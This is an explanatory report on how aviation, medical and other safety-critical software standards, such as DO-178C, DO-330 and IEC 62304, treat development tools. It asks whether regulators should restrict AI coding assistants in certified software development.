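# Should regulators restrict AI assistance in safety-critical software development?

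## Safety-critical software, its certification, and AI coding assistants

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, meters drugs in infusion pumps, brakes cars, sets railway signals and shuts down chemical plants when the pressure climbs too high. In aviation and several other fields, regulators accept such software only after its developer has shown, with documents, how the team specified, wrote and checked it. Since the early 2020s those teams have had AI coding assistants to help them: tools built on language models that write, change, test or review code. The assistant itself never flies. It stays in the developer's office, and only the code it helped to produce goes into the aircraft. (AI that runs inside the finished product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway, raises a different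 set of regulatory problems.)

### Why nobody can test a flight control exhaustively

On a fly-by-wire airliner, a computer rather than a cable connects the pilot's stick to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. The computer reads the stick, calculates how far the elevators should move at the current speed, and commands the actuators that move them. If the software commands full nose-down shortly after take-off, the crew may have only a few seconds to respond.

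*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on its general safety rule for the systems of large aircraft, gives the standard for such a function. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and any catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA puts at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. A billion flight hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no test programme could observe such a rate directly.

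Trying every possible input doesn't work either. Two 32-bit numbers, say airspeed and stick position, have about 18 billion billion combinations. Testing a million of them a second would take more than half a million years, even without accounting for data the software stores from earlier inputs. The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests and direct inspection may still be enough for simple systems. For complex or highly integrated ones, it considers exhaustive testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run.

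Regulators instead accept development assurance, in which the developer follows a planned process and keeps records that give adequate confidence that the team has found and corrected its mistakes in requirements, design and code. These records are evidence about how people made and checked the software, which is weaker than proof that the software is free of errors. The amount of evidence required rises with the harm a failure could do.

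### From severity to evidence

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. Its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The reasoning runs in four steps:

1. Before anyone writes the software, engineers carry out a safety assessment of the whole aircraft and its systems, and work out how bad the worst result of each failure would be.
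2. That severity fixes the software's criticality level, from A (the most critical) to E.
3. The level fixes a set of objectives, meaning things the developer has to show.
4. The developer does the work, keeps the evidence for each objective, and makes it available to the regulator.

The table lists the five levels. The severities and probabilities are the FAA's, and the level for each severity comes from Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a vendor's guide. The examples come from adacovex's *DO-178C DAL Levels*, the documentation of a compliance-checking tool. They are only illustrations, since a similar function could have a different level on another aircraft.

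| Level | Worst failure condition | What it means | Allowed probability per flight hour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | Flight controls |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | Autopilot |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, heavier crew workload, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | Flight management system |
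| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | Cabin pressure display |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | In-flight entertainment |

The probabilities apply to the failure of the whole system, including hardware. For the software, the levels differ in their lists of objectives. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), by two NASA researchers, gives the clearest account of those objectives and reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves mostly implicit.

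At Level D, the developer mainly has to show that the software's high-level requirements (what the software must do) faithfully carry out the requirements of the system it belongs to, and that the finished program meets those high-level requirements. Level C adds the layer in between, which consists of a software architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. Level B adds six more objectives, requires a second person to check much of the work, and demands more thorough tests. Level A adds no new claim about what the software does. On Holloway and Graydon's reading, everything it adds to Level B is meant to raise confidence in claims the developer has already made. Level E has no objectives.

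Medical, automotive and industrial standards also grade software by the harm it could do, under names of their own.

### Verification, independence and traceability

Most of the evidence comes from verification, which uses reviews, analyses and tests to show whether software meets its requirements and contains no unintended functions. Reviews cover plans and designs as well as code. Analysis replaces testing where testing would be "either inconclusive or too expensive to be conclusive", according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, another vendor's guide.

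Suppose, for example, that the system requirement for the elevator software is that above 250 knots the elevators must never move more than ten degrees. The high-level software requirement requires the program to enforce that limit. The low-level requirements settle details such as whether the limit applies at exactly 250 knots and what the program should do if the airspeed sensor sends invalid data. A programmer then writes the few lines of code that limit the command. Testers run them at 249, 250 and 251 knots, and also with a dead sensor, because the developer has to show that the program handles abnormal inputs as well as normal ones.

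Traceability records link each low-level requirement to a high-level one and to the code that implements it, and each test to the requirement it checks. An auditor can then start from either the requirements or the code. A requirement with no test is a gap in verification. Code with no requirement is arguably worse, because it may do something nobody asked for, and nobody will have written a test for it.

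At Level B the developer must also show that the tests executed every statement in the program and produced every possible outcome of each decision at least once. In the elevator example, a test suite that never went above 250 knots would fail this check because it would never trigger the limit.

Independence means that someone other than the author verifies a piece of work. Holloway and Graydon found that at Level B, DO-178C requires independence for ten objectives, in addition to the checks on test coverage. The ten include checking that the high-level requirements match the system requirements, that the algorithms are accurate, and that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Independence is meant to prevent common-cause errors, in which one mistake affects both the work and the check on it. A programmer who misreads "above 250 knots" as "at or above" will write the wrong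 code and then probably a test that passes it. A colleague who reads the requirement afresh has a fair chance of reading it correctly.

This certification process has limits unrelated to AI. DO-178C addresses whether software correctly implements its requirements, so a developer can meet every objective even if the requirements are wrong. This is why the separate safety assessment matters so much. Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C and its supporting documents often include no explanation of why a set of objectives is sufficient. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed far less on why. If nobody recorded an objective's purpose, it is hard to tell whether the objective still serves that purpose when a language model has written the code.

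### What a standard is in law

DO-178C is a standard, not a law. In the United States, the law is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation rules, which requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable. Guidance covers how applicants show this for software. The European guidance is *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an "acceptable means of compliance" (AMC) document from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. In its opening paragraph, EASA describes DO-178C as an acceptable means "but not the only means" of meeting the rules, and states that compliance is not mandatory.

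This freedom is limited because an applicant who takes another approach must meet the same legal requirements, ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and get EASA's approval for that particular product. In the United States, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) also requires anyone who chooses the means of compliance it describes to follow it in all applicable respects. Most applicants therefore have good reason to stay with DO-178C, which is hard to avoid in practice even though the law does not require it.

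DO-178C's objectives are firm, but the activities it describes for meeting them are closer to suggestions, and a developer may propose others. The committee's terms of reference also called for objectives that do not depend on any particular technology. However, under the standard's rules for development tools, a developer may have to qualify a tool, which means showing that its output can be trusted without being checked.

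A regulator that wanted to restrict AI assistance could therefore change the law, change its own guidance on what it accepts, or wait for the standards bodies to revise the standard. Changing the guidance is probably easiest, and because few applicants have reason to leave the standard route, it could constrain them almost as much as a law would.

### What AI coding assistants do

AI coding assistants now reach into every stage of the work that DO-178C covers. The EU agency that runs large border and police databases gives a stage-by-stage list in eu-LISA's *Generative AI in Software Development*:

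- **Requirements:** the tools turn meeting transcripts into structured requirements, write acceptance criteria, and flag gaps and contradictions.
- **Design:** they propose architectures and draft the specifications of interfaces from plain descriptions.
- **Code:** they generate working code from a specification, restructure old code, and translate it from one programming language to another.
- **Tests:** they write test cases and test data, and look for inputs that might break the system.
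- **Review and documents:** developers increasingly use them to support code review, and many use them to write documentation.

In a 2026 survey by the vendor Cortex, cited by eu-LISA, 85% of the software engineers surveyed used AI assistants to write new code, 73% to restructure existing code, and about 60% for tests and documentation.

AI coding assistants differ in how much work the developer delegates to them. The least autonomous suggest the next few lines inside an ordinary code editor or answer questions in a chat window, as GitHub Copilot did at first. Newer editors such as Cursor are built around the model, which can read a whole project and propose changes to many files at once. The most autonomous tools are agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, the agent plans the steps, edits files and runs other programs, and the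 developer reviews the result. These categories overlap, and Copilot now has an agent mode.

Test generation, one item in eu-LISA's list, fits poorly with verification under DO-178C. Tests that an assistant generates from a specification check whether the program does what it should, but tests generated from the code itself tend to confirm the program's existing behavior, including its mistakes. The same assistant could also easily have written both the code and the tests, which is what independence is meant to prevent when people do the work.

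### How far developers use them

AI tools have quickly become normal among developers in general. The share who used them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which draws on the yearly survey by the programmers' question-and-answer site. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of agents at work, a newer development, rose from 14% of respondents in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports far higher use in a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, with 68% using coding agents at work daily and 90% at least weekly.

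A few months' growth probably doesn't fully explain the gap between 37% and 68%. JetBrains sells coding tools, though it weights its results to correct for respondents who already know its products. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and mostly hear of the survey through the site. Both figures are rough, but even the lower one means that more than a third of respondents work with an agent every day.

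Developers are selective about which tasks they give to AI. Among AI users, 67% generate code in areas they already know and 61% use AI for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

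None of these figures separates out the people who write flight controls or pacemaker firmware. They may well use AI less than web developers do, given how much checking their code has to go through. But Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, write that language models' growing abilities have made it possible and attractive to use them for almost all tasks in engineering complex and even safety-critical systems. They add that the models remain prone to errors and that their output may fall short of the quality such systems need.

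Regulators could add no rules for AI coding assistants, on the ground that the existing objectives apply to software whoever or whatever wrote it. They could instead bar the assistants from the most critical software, such as Level A flight controls, where a mistake that slips through the checks could bring down an aircraft. The third option is tiered rules that get stricter as the software becomes more critical and as the developer relies more on the tool's output.

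## How aviation rules treat tools that write or check code

Aviation rules define a software tool as a program that people use to develop, test, analyse, produce or modify another program, so an AI coding assistant is a software tool. Under the rules for such tools, which date from 1992, developers can either check everything the tool produces, much as they would check a colleague's work, or qualify the tool and skip the checks it makes unnecessary. Whether the existing rules are adequate for AI depends largely on how that choice works in practice.

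### From four pages to a separate standard

The first two editions of the standard, DO-178 (1982) and DO-178A (1985), had no provisions on qualifying tools. DO-178B added them in December 1992, with the stated aim that a qualified tool should give at least as much confidence as the work it eliminates, reduces or automates.

DO-178B sorted tools into two types. A development tool, such as a code generator, produces output that becomes part of the airborne software, so it can introduce errors. A verification tool, such as a program that runs tests and records the results, cannot introduce errors but may miss them. Developers had to build a development tool to the same objectives as the airborne software, though they could sometimes argue for a lower level. For a verification tool, they only had to show that it did its stated job under normal conditions.

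The FAA (2003) explained the difference between verification and development tools in Order 8110.49, written for its certification staff. A faulty verification tool can let an error into the aircraft only by missing one that something else introduced, whereas a faulty development tool can introduce the error itself. A tool used for testing can still count as a development tool. The FAA's example is a tool that adds measuring code to a program for a test run and then removes it. If nobody checks the program after the removal and before it flies, the tool counts as a development tool, because it could have altered the code in some unknown way.

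All this took up less than four pages of DO-178B, according to the consultancy AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction*. In April 1999 the FAA warned in a notice, listed by the document service GlobalSpec, that people often misinterpreted the criteria and applied them inconsistently. The 2003 order devoted a chapter to clarifying them.

RTCA then restructured the rules in 2011. DO-178C now determines whether a tool needs qualification and how demanding that qualification must be, while a separate volume, DO-330, specifies what the developer must show. According to Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215* (2013), the committee wanted to encourage the use of tools, because automated tools may be more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis. It also wanted other industries to be able to use DO-330, so DO-330 leaves each industry to write its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification.

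### Three questions that decide whether a tool needs qualification

The FAA's 2003 order boiled the decision down to three questions:

1. Can the tool, in the use the developer intends, insert an error into the airborne software or fail to detect one that is already there?
2. Will the tool's output go unverified by the other checks that the standard requires?
3. Does the tool eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the standard requires, so that its output meets or replaces an objective?

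A tool must be qualified only if it could insert or miss an error, it automates work the standard requires, and its output will not be verified. A program that draws charts of the team's progress can neither insert nor miss an error, so it does not need to be qualified. A program that writes source code can insert an error, and it automates coding, which the standard requires, so it must be qualified if its output will not be verified.

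Under these rules, verification can combine reviews, analyses and automated checks by other tools, but *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) points out that together these must satisfy every objective that applies to the output. A programmer who reads an assistant's suggestion, finds it sensible and accepts it hasn't verified it in this sense.

Most tool errors don't affect safety, and Pothon lists several examples. If a code generator crashes, there is normally no code. If its output breaks the rules of the programming language, the compiler rejects it. If it writes a misleading comment or creates unused data, the program still meets its requirements. The dangerous errors produce code that runs, departs from what the developer specified, and gets past every later check. Those are also the errors that matter for AI assistants, whose mistakes can look like good code.

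The three questions no longer have official standing in the United States. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced the old order and deleted twelve chapters, including the one with the questions, because newer guidance covered the same topics or the FAA had dropped them. DO-178C follows the same reasoning, in that a tool still needs no qualification if the developer verifies its output, and AFuzion still teaches the decision as three questions.

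### Three criteria and five levels

If a tool does need qualification, DO-178C assigns it a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the airborne software is and on which of three criteria fits the tool's use:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates a verification task and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its results to justify cutting back other verification, or cutting back development work that could affect the airborne software.
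3. The tool could miss an error in its intended use, and criterion 2 does not apply.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 1 covers what DO-178B called development tools. Criteria 2 and 3 divide the old verification tools by how much work the developer wants to avoid by using them. A program used only to check source code against the project's coding standard falls under criterion 3.

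Suppose an analysis tool shows that no calculation in the elevator program can divide by zero. If the developer counts that result only towards the source code review, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also uses it to justify leaving out the code that would have handled a division by zero in flight, criterion 2 applies, because a single fault in the tool could now defeat two safeguards. DO-178C relies on several layers of checking, each of which may catch what another missed. Pothon explains that criterion 2 requires the higher qualification level because a layer has been removed.

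The extra qualification work is modest. Even for Level A software, criterion 2 requires only TQL-4, and a developer who cannot get the necessary evidence from the toolmaker may instead qualify the tool at TQL-5 and forgo using it to reduce other verification or development work.

### What TQL-5 and TQL-1 demand

At TQL-5 the evidence is almost entirely about the tool's use. The developer writes down what the project needs the tool to do, installs it on the computers where the team will work, and shows by tests that it meets those needs in normal operation. For example, a coding-standard checker might need to flag every loop that has no fixed upper limit. The testers would run it on files with and without such loops and compare its reports with the correct answers. The team must also keep the tool and its records under version control, and check whether any of the tool's known problems undermines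 the intended use. Pothon stresses that none of this requires data from the company that made the tool. Many toolmakers nevertheless sell kits of ready-made test cases with expected results, as LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* describes for its own testing products.

At TQL-1, the developer must show how the tool works internally. A code generator at this level needs written requirements that cover all its functions, including every rule for turning input into code. The requirements must also list the ways the tool can fail and how it should respond, so that a fault produces no output rather than wrong output. The tool also needs a design, reviews of the design and source code, and tests that cover both the requirements and the program's structure. TQL-1 is the only level at which the tests must exercise every external function the tool uses, such as the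 operating system's file-handling routines. If the toolmaker used other tools to produce this evidence without checking their output, those tools may need qualification too.

Rapita Systems describes the rigour needed at the highest tool qualification level as approaching that of Level A software. That is roughly appropriate for a code generator used for flight controls, since any systematic mistake in the generator would recur wherever the code uses the same construction.

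### Why developers seldom qualify the tools that write code

Given that burden, most developers have taken the other route. *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) is the best account of what they do. The FAA sponsored it, but it is not FAA policy. Kornecki's team at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University looked for qualified development tools and found only a handful. Even that information was anecdotal, because no central register exists and companies keep the data to themselves. Numerous development tools had been used on certified projects without qualification.

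Kornecki's explanation is mostly economic. DO-178B already required developers to verify the output of each step, whether a person or a program had done the work. A team that qualified its code generator would therefore spend more on qualification than it saved on verification. According to internal data from the avionics maker Honeywell, qualifying a development tool cost twenty times as much as qualifying a verification tool. That figure is one company's claim, from a presentation at an industry forum, but development tools clearly cost more to qualify.

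Other obstacles add to the cost. A toolmaker may have to disclose trade secrets to the applicant and the regulator. The design methods that a tool supports rarely outlast two aircraft programmes, which leaves little time to recover the investment. Qualification also applies to only one project. The regulator approves an aircraft or engine along with its software, but does not approve the software or the tool as a separate product. A second project can reuse much of the paperwork but has to make its own case for qualifying the tool.

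These findings rest on research from 2005, before DO-330 existed, and some of the obstacles are lower now. DO-330 divides the evidence between the toolmaker and the tool's user, which makes it easier for a company to sell the same package to many customers. However, LDRA notes that every project must still qualify its tools afresh, and that a certificate from a testing body such as TÜV has no bearing on projects under DO-330.

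Developers of certified aircraft ordinarily use code-producing tools without qualifying them and check all of the output, a practice that began long before AI assistants. But AI assistants are a new kind of tool. The translators and code generators that Kornecki studied followed rules fixed by their designers, and the simplest in-house ones were small enough for their owners to test almost exhaustively.

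### Must a tool give the same answer every time?

DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified, meaning tools that produce the same output for the same input in the same environment. People in the industry often repeat this rule, which might seem to exclude language models because they often give different answers to the same prompt.

Kornecki reports the saying but questions how much it settles. The definition covers only a tool's inputs and outputs, so one could read it as requiring no proof about the tool's inner workings. The tool's boundary is also unclear, because a development tool usually runs on an ordinary networked workstation and constantly calls the operating system, which nobody on the project can fully verify.

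The FAA had already called the usual reading of "deterministic" too restrictive. Its 2003 interpretation focuses on whether the developer can establish that the output is correct. A tool counts as deterministic for qualification if every variation that a given input might produce would pass the appropriate checks. The FAA had in mind a diagram editor that writes out its data in an order the user can't control. The order varies between runs, but the content is always correct.

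The FAA's interpretation made one exception. If a tool affects the final executable program that goes into the aircraft, the strict reading applies, and the same input must give exactly the same result. A tool that writes source code arguably falls within that exception, since its output becomes the executable program after one more step. Kornecki tried to reconcile the two readings by calling a tool deterministic if its output reflects a defined input "correctly and uniquely", and concluded that the matter was still open for discussion. In 2018 the FAA removed the chapter containing its interpretation and the three questions. The section on tool qualification in its 2017 circular does not mention determinism.

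These requirements concern only tool qualification. The rule on determinism has never applied to a tool whose output the developer verifies in full, so it does not prevent developers from using a language model that way. Whether anyone could qualify a language model is a separate dispute, which is part of the case for a ban.

### Compilers and qualified code generators

Almost every project depends on a compiler, which translates source code into the machine instructions that the aircraft's computer executes. A compiler fault could introduce an error into flight control software. Yet developers usually don't qualify compilers, and DO-178B did not expect them to. It treated a compiler as acceptable for a given product once the team had successfully verified that product. Because the tests run on the compiled program, they may catch translation errors.

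This acceptance covers one product and does not carry over to the next. Kornecki adds precautions for projects that compile automatically generated code. The generated code should be simple and use few features of the programming language. The team should already have used the same compiler on hand-written code and tested the result with complete coverage, and it should use the same compiler settings for the generated code.

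Compilers are the closest precedent for an unqualified AI assistant, because both are unqualified tools that shape the code running on the aircraft. But a compiler starts from source code that has an exact meaning and that people have already reviewed line by line, while an assistant often starts from an English sentence.

Qualified code generators take the opposite approach. In SCADE, a product of the engineering software company Ansys, engineers describe the behaviour of a control function as a formal model, and a generator translates it into source code. The model replaces the written low-level requirements. According to Pothon, the generator's qualification establishes that whatever is in the model is in the code.

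The qualification can replace the developer's work on six objectives for the source code: that it complies with the low-level requirements, matches the software architecture, is verifiable, follows the coding standard, traces fully to the requirements, and is accurate and consistent. In *Your Guide To Implementing the DO-178C Standard* (Fairclough, 2025), an Ansys engineer says SCADE users can skip detailed manual code reviews and the tests that compare the model with the code. Ansys sells SCADE, but the saving agrees with what Pothon describes.

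Qualifying a code generator can also remove the need for some testing. In one of the three scenarios in DO-330's supporting material, the developer meets the objectives for tests against low-level requirements by testing the generator on a representative set of models. The developer does this once, during qualification, and need not repeat it for each new version of the airborne software.

The developer must still work out the longest time the program could take to run and how much memory it could use, because nobody can know either until the code exists. Somebody must also confirm that the generator processed all the model files. A code generator does not verify the model, so if the model is wrong, the code will be wrong in the same way.

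A team that uses an unqualified generator gets no reduction in required testing. It may still automate part of the checking, for example with a qualified tool that compares the generated code with what the code should contain. According to Pothon, this has worked well for generators that produce configuration files or databases, where people can define the exact output in advance. For source code generated from design models, which is more complex, developers need a mix of qualified checking tools, human reviews and analyses.

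Pothon also considers an arrangement in which a second, separately built generator produces the same code and a checker compares the two versions. The generator whose code runs on the aircraft needs no qualification, while the second generator and the checker need only TQL-5, provided the developer claims credit only for verifying the source code. This is one specialist's view, and an industry forum that discussed such pairs of tools could not reach a consensus.

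### What a new version of a tool sets off

Certification projects often last longer than the tools they use. Kornecki found that developers stayed on old versions because upgrading a qualified tool, or the environment it runs in, was a reason to qualify the tool again.

DO-330 is more precise about this, and distinguishes three situations:

- If nothing has changed, a new project may reuse the earlier qualification. It must use the same version in the same environment, for the same purposes, and at the same or a less demanding TQL.
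- If only the environment has changed, say because the team has new workstations, the user can assess the effect without help from the toolmaker.
- If the tool itself has changed, somebody has to analyse the effect of the change and repeat whatever verification it calls into question.

When a developer modifies software that the regulator has already accepted, EASA's guidance calls for an analysis of what the change affects. This includes changes to tools, such as a new version or a different use, and the guidance does not limit this to qualified tools. The analysis has to describe the resulting impact and the work needed to keep meeting the objectives.

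DO-178B also called for the development plan to name the coding tools and compilers the team would use, and for the team to identify the exact executable version of each. These provisions are hard to apply to an AI assistant that runs on its vendor's servers, because the developer never holds a copy of the model and the vendor may update or withdraw it during a project. If the team verifies all the output, this probably matters little for the safety of code it has already checked. It matters more for the records, because an auditor who wants to know which tool produced a given function may find that nobody can run that tool any longer.

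### One Level A function, five ways of using tools

The earlier elevator function, with its ten-degree limit above 250 knots, is Level A software because it is a flight control. The table shows how the rules apply when its code comes from a person, a qualified generator or an unqualified AI assistant. It also covers an AI that writes the tests and an AI that reviews the code.

| Who does the work | Criterion | TQL | Checks that remain |
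|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes the code | None | None | All Level A checks |
| A qualified generator writes the code from a model | 1 | TQL-1 | Review of the model, analysis of running time and memory, confirmation that the generator processed every file, tests against the high-level requirements |
| An AI assistant writes the code and people verify all of it | None | None | All Level A checks |
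| An AI writes the tests and people review them | None | None | All Level A checks, including review of the tests and their results |
| An AI writes the tests and nobody reviews them | 3 | TQL-5 | All except the checks on the tests that the tool replaces |
| An AI reviews the code and a person reviews it too | None | None | All Level A checks |
| An AI's review replaces the person's | 3 | TQL-5 | All tests and analyses, and any part of the review that the tool's qualification does not cover |
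| An AI's review replaces the person's and justifies fewer tests | 2 | TQL-4 | The tests and analyses that the developer has not cut |

When a person writes the code using only ordinary tools such as an editor and a compiler, the team verifies the tools' output through the usual reviews, tests and coverage analysis.

When a qualified generator writes the code, nobody reads the source code, so its correctness depends on the model. An engineer who misreads "above 250 knots" as "at or above" will put that mistake in the model, and the generator will reproduce it in the code. The TQL-1 evidence does not protect against this. A careful review of the model might catch the mistake, as might a test at exactly 250 knots written from the high-level requirement.

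An AI assistant that writes code automates coding and can insert errors, but it needs no qualification because its output is still verified. The code must pass the same checks as code written by a human programmer. The team saves time on writing but none on checking, since using an unqualified tool does not let it skip any checks. The rules do not require a longer review when the assistant produced a function in seconds, or when the programmer who asked for it understands it less well than one who wrote it by hand. On the most natural reading, the programmer who accepts the code counts as its author, so someone else must do the independent check.

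The exemption applies only if the team verifies all of the assistant's output. If the team skips the source code review because the tests all passed, part of that output is unverified and Criterion 1 applies, which means TQL-1 for Level A software.

The FAA's 2003 order listed programs that generate test cases from requirements as verification tools, because a bad test can miss an error in the airborne software but cannot introduce one. An AI that writes tests needs no qualification if people review the tests against the requirements and examine the results. If the developer wants to skip that review, criterion 3 applies, and the tool needs only TQL-5, the same level as a coding-standard checker.

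If an AI reviews code that humans also review in full, the developer doesn't have to give the regulator any evidence about the tool. If the AI's review is the only evidence that the code complies with its requirements, the developer has to qualify the tool at TQL-5, or at TQL-4 if the review is also used to justify running fewer tests.

An AI that writes unchecked Level A code would need the most demanding qualification, while an AI that replaces the human reviewer of the same code would need the least demanding. The reasoning, which dates from 1992, is that a tool that misses errors does harm only if something else has made one. Even the least demanding qualification would require the developer to write down what the AI reviewer must detect and then show by tests that it detects it. That is manageable for "flag every loop without a limit" and far harder for "notice when the code departs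 from its requirements".

The old reasoning also assumes that an error and the failure to notice it are independent, which may not be true if one assistant both writes and checks the elevator code. DO-330's supporting material discusses the risk of such common-cause errors when a qualified tool checks an unqualified tool's output. It suggests that separate teams develop the two tools or that the tools use different technical methods, and it raises the problem of shared components. Pothon goes further and holds that two tools built on the same code library cannot count as dissimilar. By that standard, two copies of one language model would not count as dissimilar either, since they share far more than a library.

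The FAA's 2003 order was more direct about tools that both produce and verify software, where the developer claims credit for both functions. Unless the developer could show that neither function affected the other's output, the whole tool had to meet guidance equivalent to the level of the airborne software. For the elevator function, that level would have been Level A.

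## How medical, automotive, rail and industrial rules treat software tools

Medical, industrial, automotive and rail standards have mostly kept their own rules for tools instead of adopting DO-330. The industrial, automotive and rail standards each grade tools, but the medical software standard does not.

### Safety classes in medical software

The main standard for software in medical devices is IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It grades software by the worst harm a failure could cause. MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?*, a toolmaker's guide, gives the usual short definitions: a failure could cause no injury in class A, only non-serious injury in class B, and death or serious injury in class C.

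An infusion pump, for example, delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. Software that calculates the rate could kill a patient with an overdose, so it belongs in class C. The 2015 amendment lets the manufacturer take account of safeguards outside the software. If a separate mechanical valve makes a dangerous flow impossible, the same program could fall into a lower class. But the manufacturer can't justify a lower class by arguing that a software fault is unlikely, because it must assume for classification that the software will fail.

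Manufacturers can also divide a program so that only part of it is class C. LDRA notes that since 2015 the standard has allowed them to separate the parts in software as well as physically. A rule that barred AI from class C might therefore cover only a small part of the pump's code.

Under IEC 62304, the duties rise with the software's safety class. RespiraWorks' *Software Development Plan*, a template from an open-source ventilator project that cites the clause behind each step, requires an architecture for classes B and C but a detailed design only for class C. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a handbook from a society of regulatory professionals, says IEC 62304 defines processes rather than development techniques. The standard has no counterpart to DO-178C's rules on how much of the program the tests must exercise. Its amended text, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), also lets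 the manufacturer decide which part of the organisation does which task, according to the introduction, so it has no equivalent to aviation's requirement for independence.

### What IEC 62304 requires for tools

IEC 62304 has three short provisions that bear on development tools:

- Clause 5.1.4 applies only to class C. The development plan must name the standards, methods and tools that the team will use. RespiraWorks' template tells developers of less critical software that they can delete this part of the plan.
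- Clause 5.1.10 applies to classes B and C. The team must keep under configuration control any tool or setting that could affect the software, which means recording the version and changing it only deliberately. Compiler versions are the standard example.
- Clause 5.8.5, also for classes B and C, requires a record of the procedure and environment that produced each release.

None of these clauses requires anyone to show that a tool works, and IEC 62304 has nothing like DO-330. Its table of contents has no entry for tool qualification, and a companion report, IEC's *Medical device software* (2014), excludes software development tools from its scope.

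IEC 62304 doesn't require certificates for software tools or define what a tool must do to earn one, although the market for them can give the impression that it does. For example, Qt, which sells the code analyser Axivion, advertises a certificate from the testing body SGS-TÜV Saar that the tool is suitable for work under IEC 62304 up to class C. Qt also sells qualification kits. Such a certificate may help a manufacturer justify its choice of tool to an auditor.

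An AI coding assistant falls under clause 5.1.10 because it could affect the software. The team can record the assistant's name and model version, but, as in aviation, it can't control a model that runs on the vendor's servers. This probably matters little, even for maintenance, which IEC treats as being as important as development because many incidents result from servicing and bad updates. To patch a pump five years after its release, the team needs the old compiler to rebuild the program, but it doesn't need the old assistant because the source code is in the archive.

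### Tool validation under quality-system rules

IEC 62304 assumes that the manufacturer already has a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. The duty to check tools comes from the international standard for these systems, ISO 13485. Clause 4.1.6 requires companies to validate the software they use in the quality system, clause 7.5.6 covers production software, and clause 7.6 covers software used in monitoring and measurement. Validation means showing that the software does the job the company uses it for, and all three clauses require the effort to be proportionate to the risk.

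In the United States these clauses now have legal force. On 2 February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, replaced most of its own quality regulation, known as Part 820, with the text of ISO 13485. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall. Device makers there must follow ISO 13485 itself, whereas in aviation DO-178C is only one acceptable way to comply with the law.

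The German consultancy Johner Institute argues that clause 4.1.6 covers language models that manufacturers use to develop their products, since development is one of the processes in the quality system. It reads the clause as applying whether the manufacturer or a vendor runs the model, and as requiring the manufacturer to validate the whole system, which may include its standing prompts, and not just the model.

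Clause 4.1.6 does not exempt tools whose output people check. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, infers an exemption from the production rules, which require a manufacturer to validate a process only if later checks can't or don't verify its output, and from the principle that effort should match risk. The inference is reasonable, but an auditor could reject it.

Johner Institute then applies the exemption to particular tasks:

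| What the AI produces | Must the manufacturer validate the AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No, unless it writes critical algorithms | Compilers, reviews, analysis tools and tests all check the code |
| Software architecture | Borderline | Several later steps check it, but may miss an error |
| Test code | Borderline | Hardly anyone tests the tests, although reviews and coverage measurements help |
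| Test plans | Yes | A missing test case is hard to notice, and reviews come late, when time is short |

This is almost the reverse of the order in aviation, where an unchecked code generator needs the most demanding qualification and an unchecked test writer the least. Aviation grades a tool by how much harm it could do if nobody checked its output, while Johner Institute considers how likely later checks are to miss a mistake. Johner Institute's approach is arguably more useful for AI assistants, because their output will nearly always get some kind of check.

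The Johner Institute also warns that the exemption can stop applying over time. Developers who are used to getting good code from an assistant tend to check it less carefully, so the output may no longer be fully verified even though the procedure hasn't changed. The institute suggests training and requiring concrete review results.

If a manufacturer has to validate a language model, it first needs a set of cases with known answers. Johner Institute's example is a tool that searches customer complaints for safety problems. Several people label a few hundred complaints, and each person labels some more than once, because experts disagree with each other and with themselves. The manufacturer then measures what share of the safety complaints the tool finds, which matters more here than its overall accuracy. The manufacturer also keeps the prompts, the model and its settings under version control.

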